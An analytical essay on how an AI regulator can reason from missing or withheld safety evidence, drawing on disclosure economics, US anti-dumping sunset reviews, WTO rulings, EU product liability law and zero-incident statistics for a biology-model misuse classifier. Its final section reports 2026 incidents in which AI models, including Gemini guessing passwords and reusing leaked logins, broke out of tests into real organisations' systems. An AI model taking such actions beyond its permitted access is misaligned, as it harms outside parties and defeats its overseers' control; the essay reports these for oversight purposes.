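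A developer may also omit results because space is limited. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. A regulator who asks for a summary of five results out of twenty should likewise assume that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of the five. She has no reason to assume that they are disastrous, since the developer had to leave them out.

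### When the developer may have no evidence

The condition most likely to fail in an AI review is that the reviewer knows the evidence exists. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He mentions the possibility of dropping this assumption but doesn't pursue it. Ronald Dye's 1985 model is the best-known one that does drop it. Iakovlev and Liang group it with Milgrom's in *The Value of Context* (2024) as a model of hard information, meaning facts that a party can show or withhold but not invent.

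Suppose again that risk is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and that disclosure is free. This time a developer has evidence of its risk only with probability *q*, and a developer without evidence can't prove that it has none. The reviewer has to assign every silent developer the same risk estimate, *t*. A developer with evidence will disclose a risk below *t* and hide a risk above it.

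The estimate has to equal the true average risk of the silent developers. A share 1 − *q* of all developers have no evidence, and their average risk is ½. A share *q*(1 − *t*) are hiding a risk somewhere between *t* and 1, with an average of (1 + *t*)/2. So:

*t* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *q*(1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *t*)]

This simplifies to *qt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is:

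*t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*

With *q* = 0.75, *t* is two thirds. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no evidence. Of the 75 that do, 50 have a risk below two thirds and disclose it, and the other 25 hide theirs. The reviewer therefore faces 50 silent developers, half of whom have no evidence. Unravelling stops partway because developers with bad results can hide among those with no results.

The reviewer's estimate of 0.67 is right on average, but it is too high for developers without evidence, whose average risk is 0.5, and too low for those hiding bad results, whose average is 0.83. Asking developers whether they ran the test is therefore very useful. A developer that has not run it would want to say so, since the reviewer would then lower her estimate to 0.5. If she could trust the answers, developers with bad results could no longer pass as developers that had not run the test. A penalty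 for false statements, such as the one in California's SB 53, gives her some reason to trust the answers, and a log of all the tests a developer has run would give her more.

#### What a duty to test changes

A legal duty to run a test raises *q*, so the reviewer can infer more from silence. Some developers will still ignore the duty or fail to finish the test in time, so *q* won't reach 100%.

| Developers with evidence (*q*) | Reviewer's estimate for a silent developer (*t*) | Silent developers with no evidence |
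|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.56 | 80% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 96% | 0.83 | 20% |
| 100% | 1 | None |

If a duty to run the test raises *q* from 75% to 96%, developers with evidence of a risk between 0.67 and 0.83 start disclosing it, even though the law doesn't require disclosure. The duty also hurts a developer that couldn't run the test, because the reviewer now estimates its risk at 0.83 instead of 0.67. A regulator who introduces such a duty should therefore give developers a way to prove they couldn't comply.

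A duty to disclose results is no substitute for a duty to test. Suppose a developer knows nothing about its own risk and is deciding whether to pay for a test. If disclosure is voluntary and *q* is 75%, the developer can expect the reviewer's estimate of its risk to average 0.44 if it runs the test and publishes only a good result, compared with 0.67 if it doesn't run the test. The developer therefore has a good reason to run it.

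If the law forces developers to disclose every result and they all comply, the reviewer knows that a silent developer has not run the test, so she estimates its risk at 0.5. If the developer runs the test, her estimate will still be 0.5 on average, because it must publish bad results as well as good ones. The developer therefore gains nothing on average by paying for the test, and has a reason to avoid it if it suspects a bad result. Regulators who want the evidence need to require both the test and the disclosure.

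### Whether people are suspicious enough

The analysis so far assumes that the reviewer draws the right conclusion from silence. Suppose instead that every developer has evidence, but she treats a silent developer as average, with a risk of 0.5. Developers with a risk above 0.5 will then stay silent, and their true average is 0.75. She therefore underestimates their risk. She also receives less evidence than a fully sceptical reviewer would, because all developers would disclose to a fully sceptical reviewer.

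Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people disclose information and interpret silence. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act with or without it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

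Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would act, and on average they predicted this correctly. A developer that deals with the same regulator every six months will probably also learn how much it can get away with withholding, so a regulator known for overlooking gaps should expect more gaps.

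Regulators rarely get repeated feedback in AI reviews. A regulator who wrongly gives a silent developer the benefit of the doubt may never see the result it withheld. She could get some feedback by choosing a few silent developers at random each year, running the missing tests herself and comparing the results with what she had assumed. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers to "understand the sound of silence". A regulator could do this simply by publishing a list of the results each developer was asked for and did not supply.

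#### The experiment with AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of how people use partial information about AI systems. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each. Participants judged whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which the researchers called lemons, were right only 15% of the time.

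Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw a label for each system's accuracy in tests, but not the quality of the data behind it. A low accuracy label always meant the system was a lemon, but a high label was less reliable because a third of the lemons also had one. Participants made ten decisions in each of the three tasks and earned 30 coins for each correct answer.

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a random system is good | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Extra coins per task with labels |
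|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 36 |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | 24 |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

With three lemons, the labels were worth slightly more than one extra correct answer in ten. Participants delegated about as often with labels as without them, but they chose better systems. With nine lemons, even a system with a high label was probably bad, and participants delegated far too often. A regulator who receives only one favourable figure should likewise consider how common unsafe systems are before she treats it as reassuring.

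People who saw only the names learned surprisingly little, even though they found out after each decision whether it had been correct. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on feedback to correct misplaced trust.

The study can't show how people react to deliberate silence. Erlei and colleagues decided what to reveal, so no seller was hiding the data-quality scores for its own benefit, and participants had no reason to think worse of a system because its score was missing. The participants were also members of the public, not professional reviewers. The game by Jin and colleagues is the better guide to suspicion of withheld evidence, though it didn't involve AI. Both experiments suggest that a regulator should write down in advance how she will treat a missing result, rather than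 rely on her impression of the file.

### Before treating silence as bad news

The regulator waiting for the classifier's miss rate should first ask whether the developer had to run the test. A developer that has signed the European Code must report all relevant evaluation results, so a missing figure means that it either didn't measure the rate or broke the Code. A developer covered only by SB 53 may never have run the test, because that law doesn't require it. A clear request with a deadline narrows the difference between the two cases, because "we never measured it" is a much weaker explanation six months after the request than on the day it was made.

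The reviewer also has to ask whether the developer could have produced the evidence. A developer can easily run a fixed set of dangerous requests through its own classifier, but it can't count the attackers whom the classifier discouraged or hand over logs that business customers have encrypted with their own keys. She can't hold missing evidence against a developer if no developer could have supplied it, however safe its model.

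If the developer gives a reason for withholding a result, the reviewer should consider whether it would have given the same reason had the result been good. Publishing the requests that got past a safeguard could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold them whatever the miss rate, but not a reason to withhold the rate itself. Anthropic had a better reason for leaving out Opus 4.6's score on rare misbehaviour. It didn't trust the score, which was low and would have made the model look safer.

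METR could confirm this only by seeing the score. A regulator should offer a similar private check, using an outside expert if the developer doesn't want to show the material to officials. If the developer accepts, she no longer has to infer anything from its silence. If it refuses, secrecy is a much less plausible explanation for the silence. How far she may act on that inference depends on the law. But if she also knows that the developer ran the test, she should estimate the miss rate near the high end of the plausible range and tell the developer what evidence would change her mind.

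## How the law treats a party that does not answer

A regulator who suspects that a developer is hiding a bad result needs legal authority to act. Under AI law, she can do little except impose fines, such as those in the EU's AI Act for incomplete answers, and fining the developer doesn't reveal how often its classifier fails. Trade officials have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. Every five years they have to decide whether to keep a duty on certain imports, and the foreign companies with the best evidence sometimes don't respond to requests for it.

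### Five-year reviews of import duties

A company dumps goods when it exports them for less than their normal value, which is usually the price it charges at home. If dumping harms domestic producers, the importing country can charge an anti-dumping duty on the goods. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must end such a duty within five years, unless a "sunset review" finds that both the dumping and the harm would probably continue or come back without it. In the United States, the duty stays only if the Commerce Department makes that finding about the dumping and the International Trade Commission makes it about the harm.

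Both bodies ask the two sides for evidence. Domestic producers normally want to keep the duty and foreign exporters want to end it, so their silence has opposite legal consequences. The U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* requires Commerce to revoke the duty within 90 days, without making any forecast, if nobody on the domestic side responds. The eCFR's *Sunset reviews under section 751(c) of the Act* gives domestic companies only 15 days to announce that they will take part. One complete response from any of them is normally enough to keep the review going.

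If exporters don't respond, Commerce goes ahead without them. It normally holds a full review only if it receives complete responses from companies that account for more than half of the exports to the United States over the previous five years. Otherwise it holds an expedited review, which takes 120 days instead of 240, includes no preliminary decision, and doesn't normally involve verifying the facts. An exporter with 40% of the trade could answer every question and still get the shorter review because its competitors didn't reply. The Commission has its own expedited procedure, in which the parties may comment on what it should decide, but it disregards any new facts in their comments, according to the eCFR.

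A typical case concerned French sorbitol, a sweetener. The Department of Commerce opened the review in October 1998. The American industry sent a complete response and the French exporters sent nothing. In its *Final Results of Expedited Sunset Review*, the department concluded that ending the duty would probably lead to more dumping.

Both defaults follow from the five-year rule, under which a duty ends unless officials find a reason to keep it. Commerce can end a duty without any evidence, so it needs nothing from a domestic industry that does not respond. To keep a duty, Commerce has to make a forecast, and it has less evidence for that forecast when an exporter does not respond.

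Commerce relies mostly on past data to judge whether dumping would return. The U.S. Code's *Special rules for section 1675(b) and 1675(c) reviews* require it to consider the dumping margins it has already calculated (the gap between the normal value and the export price) and the volume of imports before and after the duty began. A recent margin of zero does not require Commerce to conclude that dumping won't return. This is sensible because the exporter may have raised its prices only because of the duty, just as attackers may have stayed away from a biology model only because of its classifier. For the same reason, the Commission must consider whether any improvement in the domestic industry is related to the duty.

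An exporter's failure to answer Commerce is poor evidence that it intends to dump if it has other good reasons for staying silent. It can formally waive its part in the dumping review and still argue before the Commission that ending the duty would not harm American producers. The duty ends if either body finds for the exporter, so it may spend its money on the stronger argument. It may also find that lawyers would cost more than a small duty.

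### Filling a gap and drawing an adverse inference

American trade law has two remedies for missing evidence, and only the second requires a party to be at fault. Under the first, set out in the U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, officials must use the "facts otherwise available" if necessary information is missing from the record, or if a party withholds information, misses a deadline, seriously obstructs the proceeding or supplies facts that officials can't verify. The U.S. Court of International Trade describes this remedy as a way to fill gaps in the information.

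To draw an adverse inference, officials must also find that the party failed to cooperate "by not acting to the best of its ability". They may then choose from the available facts those that count against that party. These facts can come from the domestic industry's original complaint, earlier decisions or anything else in the file. Officials must check any second-hand information they rely on against independent sources where practicable, but they needn't check a margin that they applied earlier in the same proceeding. According to the official explanation of the law, which the U.S. Court of International Trade reproduces, the purpose of these inferences is to ensure that a party does not get a better result by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating fully.

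Suppose the developer of the biology classifier never sends the new version's miss rate, and the regulator has three other figures. The developer's tests of a very similar version last year gave 2%, the regulator's own small test of the new version gave 5%, and a university laboratory reported 12%. If the developer couldn't supply the result, the regulator should weigh the three figures by their quality and might settle on about 5%. If the developer had the result and refused to send it, she could use the laboratory's 12%, after checking that its method was sound. She couldn't use 40%, though a fully sceptical buyer in Grossman's or Milgrom's model might well suspect it, because an adverse inference in trade law is a choice among known facts and no such figure is in her file.

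In 2015 Congress gave Commerce more freedom when it draws an adverse inference. Commerce may apply the highest margin from any stage of the same case. It doesn't have to estimate what the margin would have been if the exporter had cooperated, or show that the margin it chose reflects the exporter's "commercial reality".

A margin chosen this way is closer to a penalty than to an estimate. That may be tolerable for an import duty, but a safety regulator will want to use the miss rate for other decisions, such as which models to test next or whether to warn public health officials. If she records 12% as a penalty and her colleagues later read it as a measurement, they will misjudge the risk. She should record her best estimate separately from the figure she applies in response to the developer's refusal.

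### The WTO ruling on silence

Until 2005, American rules on sunset reviews went well beyond letting Commerce choose unfavourable facts. If an exporter waived its part in the review, the statute required Commerce to conclude that it was likely to dump. A regulation also treated any exporter that filed no response, or an incomplete one, as having waived its part. If an exporter left out one required table of sales figures, Commerce had to find that it was likely to dump, whatever else was in the file.

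Argentina challenged these rules at the WTO after a sunset review of the duty on its steel pipe for oil wells. Commerce set the duty at 1.36% in 1995. Siderca, the only Argentine exporter that took part in the original investigation, then stopped selling this pipe to the United States. In the review, which began in 2000, Commerce still concluded that dumping had continued throughout the life of the duty and would probably continue if the duty ended.

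On appeal, the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, held in *United States* (2004) that both the statutory provision and the regulation broke the five-year rule. Because Commerce had to find dumping likely regardless of the evidence, the Appellate Body considered these findings "merely assumptions". To keep a duty, a government must reach a reasoned conclusion from positive evidence.

The United States argued, reasonably, that a finding about one exporter was only an intermediate step, because Commerce then looked at all the evidence to decide whether the duty on the whole country should continue. The Appellate Body replied that this final decision would still rest partly on an assumption. The United States also couldn't name any review in which Commerce, after making such a finding about an exporter that had waived participation, decided that dumping was unlikely for the country as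 a whole.

The Appellate Body did not require Commerce to ignore an exporter's silence. It accepted a decision against silent exporters if the domestic industry's evidence supported that decision. It also accepted that an exporter that sends nothing by a reasonable deadline can lose the right to submit evidence later or ask for a hearing, and it considered that loss the exporter's own fault.

An incomplete answer was different from no answer. An exporter that has sent some of the information Commerce requested has shown that it wants to participate, and what it sent may be relevant. Commerce had to consider this evidence and give the exporter a chance to answer its opponents.

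Under the ruling, a silent exporter can therefore forfeit its right to be heard, but Commerce still needs evidence. The Appellate Body held this even though it recognised that exporters often have the best evidence of their own future prices. An AI regulator could reasonably do the same. After the deadline, she could refuse late submissions from a silent developer, but she would still need facts to support her forecast.

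#### How the United States changed its rules

The Department of Commerce's *Procedures for Conducting Five-Year ("Sunset") Reviews of Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Orders* (October 2005) amended the department's regulation to remove the rule that treated silence as a waiver. When exporters don't respond, Commerce now decides from the whole record, and can still use the facts available to fill gaps. An exporter that wants to waive participation in a review must state in writing that it is likely to dump if the duty ends.

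Congress did not change the statute, so Commerce must still find dumping likely for any exporter that waives. But that finding now rests on some evidence, the exporter's own admission. Argentina considered this inadequate, and in 2006 a WTO panel agreed. The panel feared that one exporter's admission could decide the outcome for others that had admitted nothing or had submitted evidence in their own favour.

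The Appellate Body reversed the panel on this point in April 2007, according to the US trade representative's summary of the dispute, *Sunset Reviews of Anti-Dumping Measures on Oil Country Tubular Goods from Argentina*. The panel's worry is still a useful warning for AI reviews. If one developer admits that its classifier is easy to get round, a regulator learns something about that classifier but very little about a competitor's.

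Commerce also had to repeat its review of the Argentine pipe, and in December 2005 it again found that dumping was likely. According to the WTO's 2007 decision, the panel concluded that this second finding also lacked a sufficient factual basis, because the evidence on past dumping and import volumes was too weak. Commerce had changed its rule about silence, but it still lacked the facts it needed about Argentina.

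#### A habit of assuming the worst

Argentina also claimed that whenever a case met at least one of three criteria in a Commerce policy document, officials found dumping likely without considering anything else. The first panel ruled that this part of the policy broke the five-year rule. In 2004 the Appellate Body reversed that ruling because the panel had relied on overall statistics and had not examined the individual cases.

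Gene Grossman of Princeton (not Sanford Grossman, of the apple-box example) and Wauters, in *United States*, thought this part of the decision unfortunate. They argued that the Appellate Body had made it very hard to challenge laws and practices that allow a government to break WTO rules without requiring it to.

The same criticism applies to AI reviews. A developer can easily point to a written rule that treats every missing test as proof of danger. If the regulator has no such rule but always reaches that conclusion, a developer will find it much harder to show that the regulator has stopped looking at the evidence. She can make her decisions easier to check by giving written reasons that name the facts she used in place of the missing ones.

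### Product liability and the presumption of a defect

European courts will soon be able to draw a stronger conclusion from missing evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems used over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

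Suppose someone uses the biology model to make a toxin, and an injured person sues the developer. The claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. If the claimant then requests it, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose its safeguard tests, the court must presume that the product was defective.

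The developer can rebut the presumption, for instance by producing good evidence that the safeguard worked, and the claimant still has to prove the injury and show that the defect caused it. Other presumptions in the Directive help with causation, including one for claimants who face excessive difficulty because of technical complexity and can show that a causal link is likely. If the developer later created the defect through an update under its control, it can't defend itself merely by showing that the classifier was strict when it was released.

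A mandatory presumption works quite differently from the American rule that the WTO rejected, although the two sound alike. Under the presumption, the claimant must make a plausible case before the developer has to disclose anything, and the developer may answer with evidence. Under the old American regulation, Commerce drew its conclusion about a silent exporter without any such case from the other side, and it could not consider an exporter's incomplete evidence in its finding about that exporter.

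The European Commission had proposed a similar rule for fault-based claims in its AI Liability Directive of 2022. If a defendant ignored a court order to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption too. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claimants must rely on national law to show that a developer was careless.

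A regulator can't use the product liability presumption at a review, because it applies only in lawsuits by people who claim to have suffered damage. It would also help her less than it helps a judge, because she has to forecast what will happen if she allows a looser classifier, while the judge has to decide whether a product was defective when it hurt someone.

Even if she presumes that the new classifier misses far too many dangerous requests, her forecast also requires evidence of how much the model could help someone who gets past the classifier and how likely people are to try. The developer's refusal to send its test results might justify a pessimistic view of those results, but not of the number of attackers, which the tests would not have measured.

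### A developer that files no safeguard tests

The regulator should first check whether she needs the missing tests. If the strict classifier stays until the developer justifies a looser one, she can refuse permission without estimating the miss rate. She can let the law's default apply, as Commerce does when no domestic company responds. But if the restriction ends unless she shows that it is still necessary, she will need some evidence of future risk, as Commerce does when exporters don't respond.

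She also has to find out whether the developer refused to answer or was unable to. The Product Liability Directive limits disclosure to evidence at the defendant's disposal. Its recitals extend this to documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, but they don't require it to run a new test. A developer that never measured its classifier's miss rate therefore has no miss rate to disclose, although the claimant may still be able to use one of the other presumptions.

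That limit makes sense in a lawsuit, where the court is mainly trying to find out what happened, but at a review it would reward a developer for not testing. The American trade standard suits a review better because it concerns what a party could have done, and most developers could have run this test. A company with six employees might need more time than OpenAI, and a regulator who wants an honest answer should allow that time.

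The following table applies these distinctions to some likely responses.

| What the developer does | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|
| Sends results for requests in English but not for other languages | Use the English results, and fill the gap from other evidence if the rest don't arrive |
| Has the results but refuses to send them | Rely on the least favourable figure in her file that she can corroborate |
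| Has no results but could run the test | Set a deadline for the test, and treat a missed deadline as a refusal unless there is a good excuse |
| Cannot read logs that its customers have encrypted | Look for other evidence, perhaps from the customers, without drawing an adverse inference |
| Declines to take part but admits that the looser version would probably miss more requests | Treat the admission as evidence about this classifier only |

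The incomplete answer in the first row will probably cause the most arguments. A developer could send a few flattering results to look cooperative. The regulator should still consider them, as Commerce must, but she can give them little weight. She can also draw an adverse inference about the languages whose results the developer withheld.

In a full review, Commerce normally verifies the facts only if it has preliminarily concluded that dumping is unlikely to return and that conclusion doesn't rest on margins it calculated earlier. It therefore mainly checks new evidence that would lead it to lift a duty. An AI regulator with a small staff could likewise start with the results that would justify loosening a safeguard, since the developer has the strongest reason to make those look good.

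### Where the comparison with trade breaks down

Sunset reviews depend heavily on the domestic industry. American pipe makers know the market, can afford lawyers and lose money if the duty ends too early. When an exporter does not respond, Commerce can base its decision on their evidence. The WTO could forbid Commerce to rely on assumptions and still leave it able to keep a duty, because another party usually had a reason to supply the missing evidence.

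The biology classifier has no comparable defender. It protects people who might one day be victims of an attack, but those people don't know who they are, have no test results, and won't file a notice within 15 days. If a legislature copied word for word the American rule on domestic parties that don't respond, the classifier would lapse because nobody had asked to keep it.

The people who do write to the regulator, such as nurses and students, will often want a looser classifier because they know exactly how the current one hinders them. Competing developers have the technical knowledge to criticise the developer's claims, but they can't inspect a closed system, and they may prefer a lenient standard that they can meet themselves. University researchers and safety organisations are the most likely to oppose the developer, but they usually need its permission to run the most useful tests.

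This weakens the adverse inference as well. Suppose the only figure in the regulator's file is last year's 2%, which came from the developer. Even if she is certain that the developer is hiding something, she has no less favourable figure to choose until she runs a test or gets somebody else to run one.

Evidence also goes out of date faster in AI than in trade cases. In a sunset review, Commerce will depart from its earlier margins only in "the most extraordinary circumstances", even though some of them may be more than five years old. This is defensible for steel pipe, which changes slowly, but a classifier may be obsolete within six months.

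An exporter that ignores the Commerce Department usually has something to lose, because the duty will probably continue, but a developer may not. If a restriction lapses unless the regulator produces fresh evidence, as emergency orders would under the FRONTIER bill, the developer can gain by withholding that evidence. If the developer has already loosened a voluntary safeguard, it has nothing to ask the regulator for. In either case, an adverse inference will discourage silence only if it leads to a consequence the developer wants to avoid.

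WTO rules let a duty stay in force beyond five years while officials finish a review they began on time. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from escaping a restriction by delaying until it expires. It would also tempt the regulator to leave reviews unfinished, so the regulator would need a deadline too. The US Commerce Department, for example, normally has 240 days for a full review and can add no more than 90 if the case is extraordinarily complicated.

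## Forecasting risk from a record without incidents

Even when a developer answers every question, the regulator still has to forecast the risk. The developer of the biology classifier may truthfully report that it knows of no misuse in six months, and argue that the classifier is therefore unnecessary. But the classifier was on throughout that period, so the regulator has to predict what would happen without it.

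### Risk with the measure and risk without it

Let *R*₁ be the chance of serious harm over the next six months if the classifier stays, and *R*₀ the chance if the developer removes it. The difference, *R*₀ − *R*₁, is the risk that the classifier prevents. A clean record is evidence about *R*₁, but the case for removing the classifier depends on *R*₀. (A looser classifier would fall somewhere between the two.)

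Suppose a regulator doesn't know which of two models she is dealing with. The first can't help an attacker, so its risk is zero with or without the classifier. The second could help, and its chance of causing serious harm in six months is 10% without the classifier and 0.1% with it. With the classifier in place, six clean months are certain for the first model and 99.9% likely for the second. If the regulator began by thinking the two equally likely, the clean record should raise her confidence that she has the harmless model from 50% to 50.03%. Trade officials have the same difficulty with an exporter that stopped dumping while a duty was in force.

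To learn about *R*₀, she needs evidence from a setting without the classifier. The simplest evidence is a test with the classifier switched off, which shows whether the model can give dangerous help. Anthropic found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could. But harm also requires someone to seek that help and use it successfully. The classifier's log of blocked requests is some evidence of how many people try, if experts check which requests were serious. The log probably understates how many would try if the classifier were removed, since people who expected a refusal may never have asked.

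Evidence can also come from comparable systems without a classifier. If people can download a model of similar ability, its history may show how they use it. However, nobody keeps central logs of downloaded copies, so a lack of known incidents is even weaker evidence of low risk there. The model's availability does support a different argument for removing the classifier, which is that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

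The most direct evidence comes from removing the measure in stages. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that was short of beds with heart monitors and put low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, none had suffered a cardiac arrest. This is direct evidence about the risk without a monitor, but the sample is small and provides little information about patients at higher risk. A developer could likewise switch off its classifier for a few hospitals that it has vetted, but it would learn little about anonymous users.

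Staged removal is a poor way to investigate a harm that could kill thousands of people the first time it happens. A safer first step is to run the looser classifier silently while the strict one still makes the decisions. Experts can then examine the requests that only the looser one would have allowed, and see what it misses without anyone receiving a dangerous answer. However, attackers will not yet have had a chance to adapt to the looser classifier.

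### The rule of three

A record without incidents limits how high *R*₁ can plausibly be. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the calculation to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or serious complications.

If each use of a system has the same chance *p* of an incident, and the uses are independent, the chance of no incidents in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

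(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With no incidents in 1,000 uses, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, 1,000 uses without an incident would happen less than 5% of the time. The approximation is good even for small numbers of uses. With 20 uses, it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

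Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk per operation ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. The bound was higher for series with fewer operations, so a higher bound doesn't mean that the surgeons were more dangerous.

The choice of unit can make the bound look more impressive than it is. If 1,000 laboratories sent the biology model a million questions, the developer could report an upper bound of three incidents per million questions instead of three per 1,000 laboratories. Both bounds correspond to up to three expected incidents over another period with the same amount of use. A regulator can avoid being misled by converting the rate back into an expected number of incidents.

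### From 0.3% to 15%

Suppose those 1,000 laboratories used the model for six months with the strict classifier on, and the developer reports no incidents. An incident is a case in which somebody at a laboratory obtained help that experts would judge dangerous. The regulator can take three steps to estimate an upper bound on the risk without the classifier.

1. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% of laboratories for incidents that the developer detects and reports.
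2. If it detects and reports only a fifth of incidents, the bound for all incidents is 0.3% / 0.2, or 1.5%.
3. If the classifier stops 90% of harm, that 1.5% is the tenth that gets through, so the bound without the classifier is 1.5% / 0.1, or 15%.

If the developer removes the classifier, 150 of the 1,000 laboratories could therefore have an incident in the next six months, even though the record contains no incidents. It is also possible that no laboratory will have one, because the model may never have been dangerous.

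#### How each assumption can fail

The first step assumes that the laboratories are independent and that future users will resemble them. If the 1,000 laboratories belong to 50 organisations, each with its own rules and staff training, the effective number may be closer to 50, which raises the first bound from 0.3% to about 6%. Independence also fails if somebody publishes a jailbreak, because many users could then get past the classifier in the same week. Future users may differ from current ones, since removing the classifier could attract customers who had stayed away because of it.

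The one-fifth detection rate in the second step is hard to estimate because nobody can count missed incidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before believing a report of none. A regulator could estimate the detection rate by planting 20 artificial incidents in the logs and counting how many the developer's staff find. If they found four, the estimate would be one fifth, but with only 20 planted incidents the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 44%. The bound in the second step could then be anywhere from 0.7% to 5%. Skilled attackers are probably also harder to detect than the planted examples, so the developer's detection rate for serious incidents could be lower still.

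*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug regulators' guidance that companies should not estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. For a side effect that never appeared in trials and was found only later, the guidance recommends the rule of three instead, which uses the number of people in the trials. This can make a rare side effect look more common than it is, but dividing the number of voluntary reports by the number of users mostly measures people's willingness to report.

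The third step depends on the 90% blocking rate, which would usually come from the developer's tests against known attacks. New attacks may succeed more often. The step also assumes that the same people would make the same attempts with the classifier off. If the classifier discourages people from trying, it prevents harm beyond the attempts it blocks, and the bound should be higher than 15%.

The table below shows how much the answer depends on the second and third assumptions. Each figure is the upper bound on the share of laboratories that would have an incident without the classifier, given no reported incidents at 1,000 laboratories.

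| Share of incidents detected and reported | Classifier stops 50% | Classifier stops 90% | Classifier stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 3% | 30% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 6% | 60% |
| 20% | 3% | 15% | No limit |
| 5% | 12% | 60% | No limit |

A clean record becomes less informative about *R*₀ as the classifier gets better. If the classifier stops 99% of harm and the developer detects a fifth of incidents, the calculated upper limit on *R*₀ is more than 100%, so the record doesn't constrain it. A developer that claims a very high blocking rate therefore can't use its clean record to argue that the classifier was never needed.

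#### An upper bound is not a best estimate

The 15% is a 95% bound only if the other two figures are exactly right. It is also a bad estimate of the expected risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in further calculations, and recommends being "candid" instead of "conservative" by using all the available information.

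A simple way to get an expected value is to start by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After 1,000 uses without an incident, the average rate, weighted by how likely each rate now is, is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The same two corrections then give an expected value of about 5% without the classifier, a third of the 15% upper bound. A regulator who used 15% as the expected value would overestimate the classifier's benefit, and might keep it in place even if that benefit is too small to justify blocking nurses' questions.

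The 5% isn't very reliable either, because it comes from treating every rate as equally likely at the start, which gives an average of 50%. Few biologists would accept that starting point. If tests with the classifier off show that the model gives attackers almost no help, she should start with a much lower figure. It makes sense to write down both the best estimate, with its reasons, and the highest risk that the record can't rule out.

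### Worst-case bounds when records are missing

Correcting for undetected incidents requires a guess about the detection rate. When the regulator knows which records are missing, she can calculate a range without that guess. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 laboratories encrypt their logs with keys the regulator doesn't have, and complete logs from the other 800 show no incidents. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 could have had an incident, so the share of laboratories with one was between zero and 20%.

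*Missing data as data* illustrates the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents say that nobody burgled them, burglary must at least be rare. If only 10% say so and the rest don't reply, up to 90% could have been victims. So a developer should ask its customers to say explicitly if they found no incidents, and shouldn't assume that customers who didn't reply found none.

A range from zero to 20% is accurate but not very useful. The regulator can narrow it with an assumption she is prepared to defend, for instance that laboratories with encrypted logs have at most ten times the incident rate of the others. The rule of three gives a bound of 3/800, or 0.375%, for the 800, and therefore 3.75% for the 200 with encrypted logs. The weighted average of these bounds is about 1%. Stating the assumption lets anyone who disagrees challenge it directly. Inspecting even 20 of the missing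 logs, with the laboratories' permission, would give some evidence of whether the tenfold limit is reasonable.

### What a review in June 2026 would have missed

Reports of incidents also take time to arrive. In 2026 three developers discovered, weeks or months after the events, that their models had broken into real organisations during tests or training.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned |
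|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it |
| Google's Gemini breached three companies | May | Late July | The public learned on 18 September; Google says it also told the companies and federal authorities |
| An OpenAI model breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | The government received an email on 10 September; the public learned later that month |

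Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates of Anthropic's breaches. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* describes Google's case. The testing firm Irregular had told Gemini to retrieve data from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and had left internet access open by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords in one run and used login details from public code repositories in two others.

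The Medicare breach, all three of Google's breaches and the earliest of Anthropic's had happened by 30 June. A regulator checking that day whether any model had broken into an outside system during testing would have found no public report of them. Asking the companies privately wouldn't have helped much. Google heard about its breaches from Irregular in late July, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the July attack on Hugging Face. In June, both could have honestly answered that they knew of no such incident, so a penalty for false statements would have made no difference.

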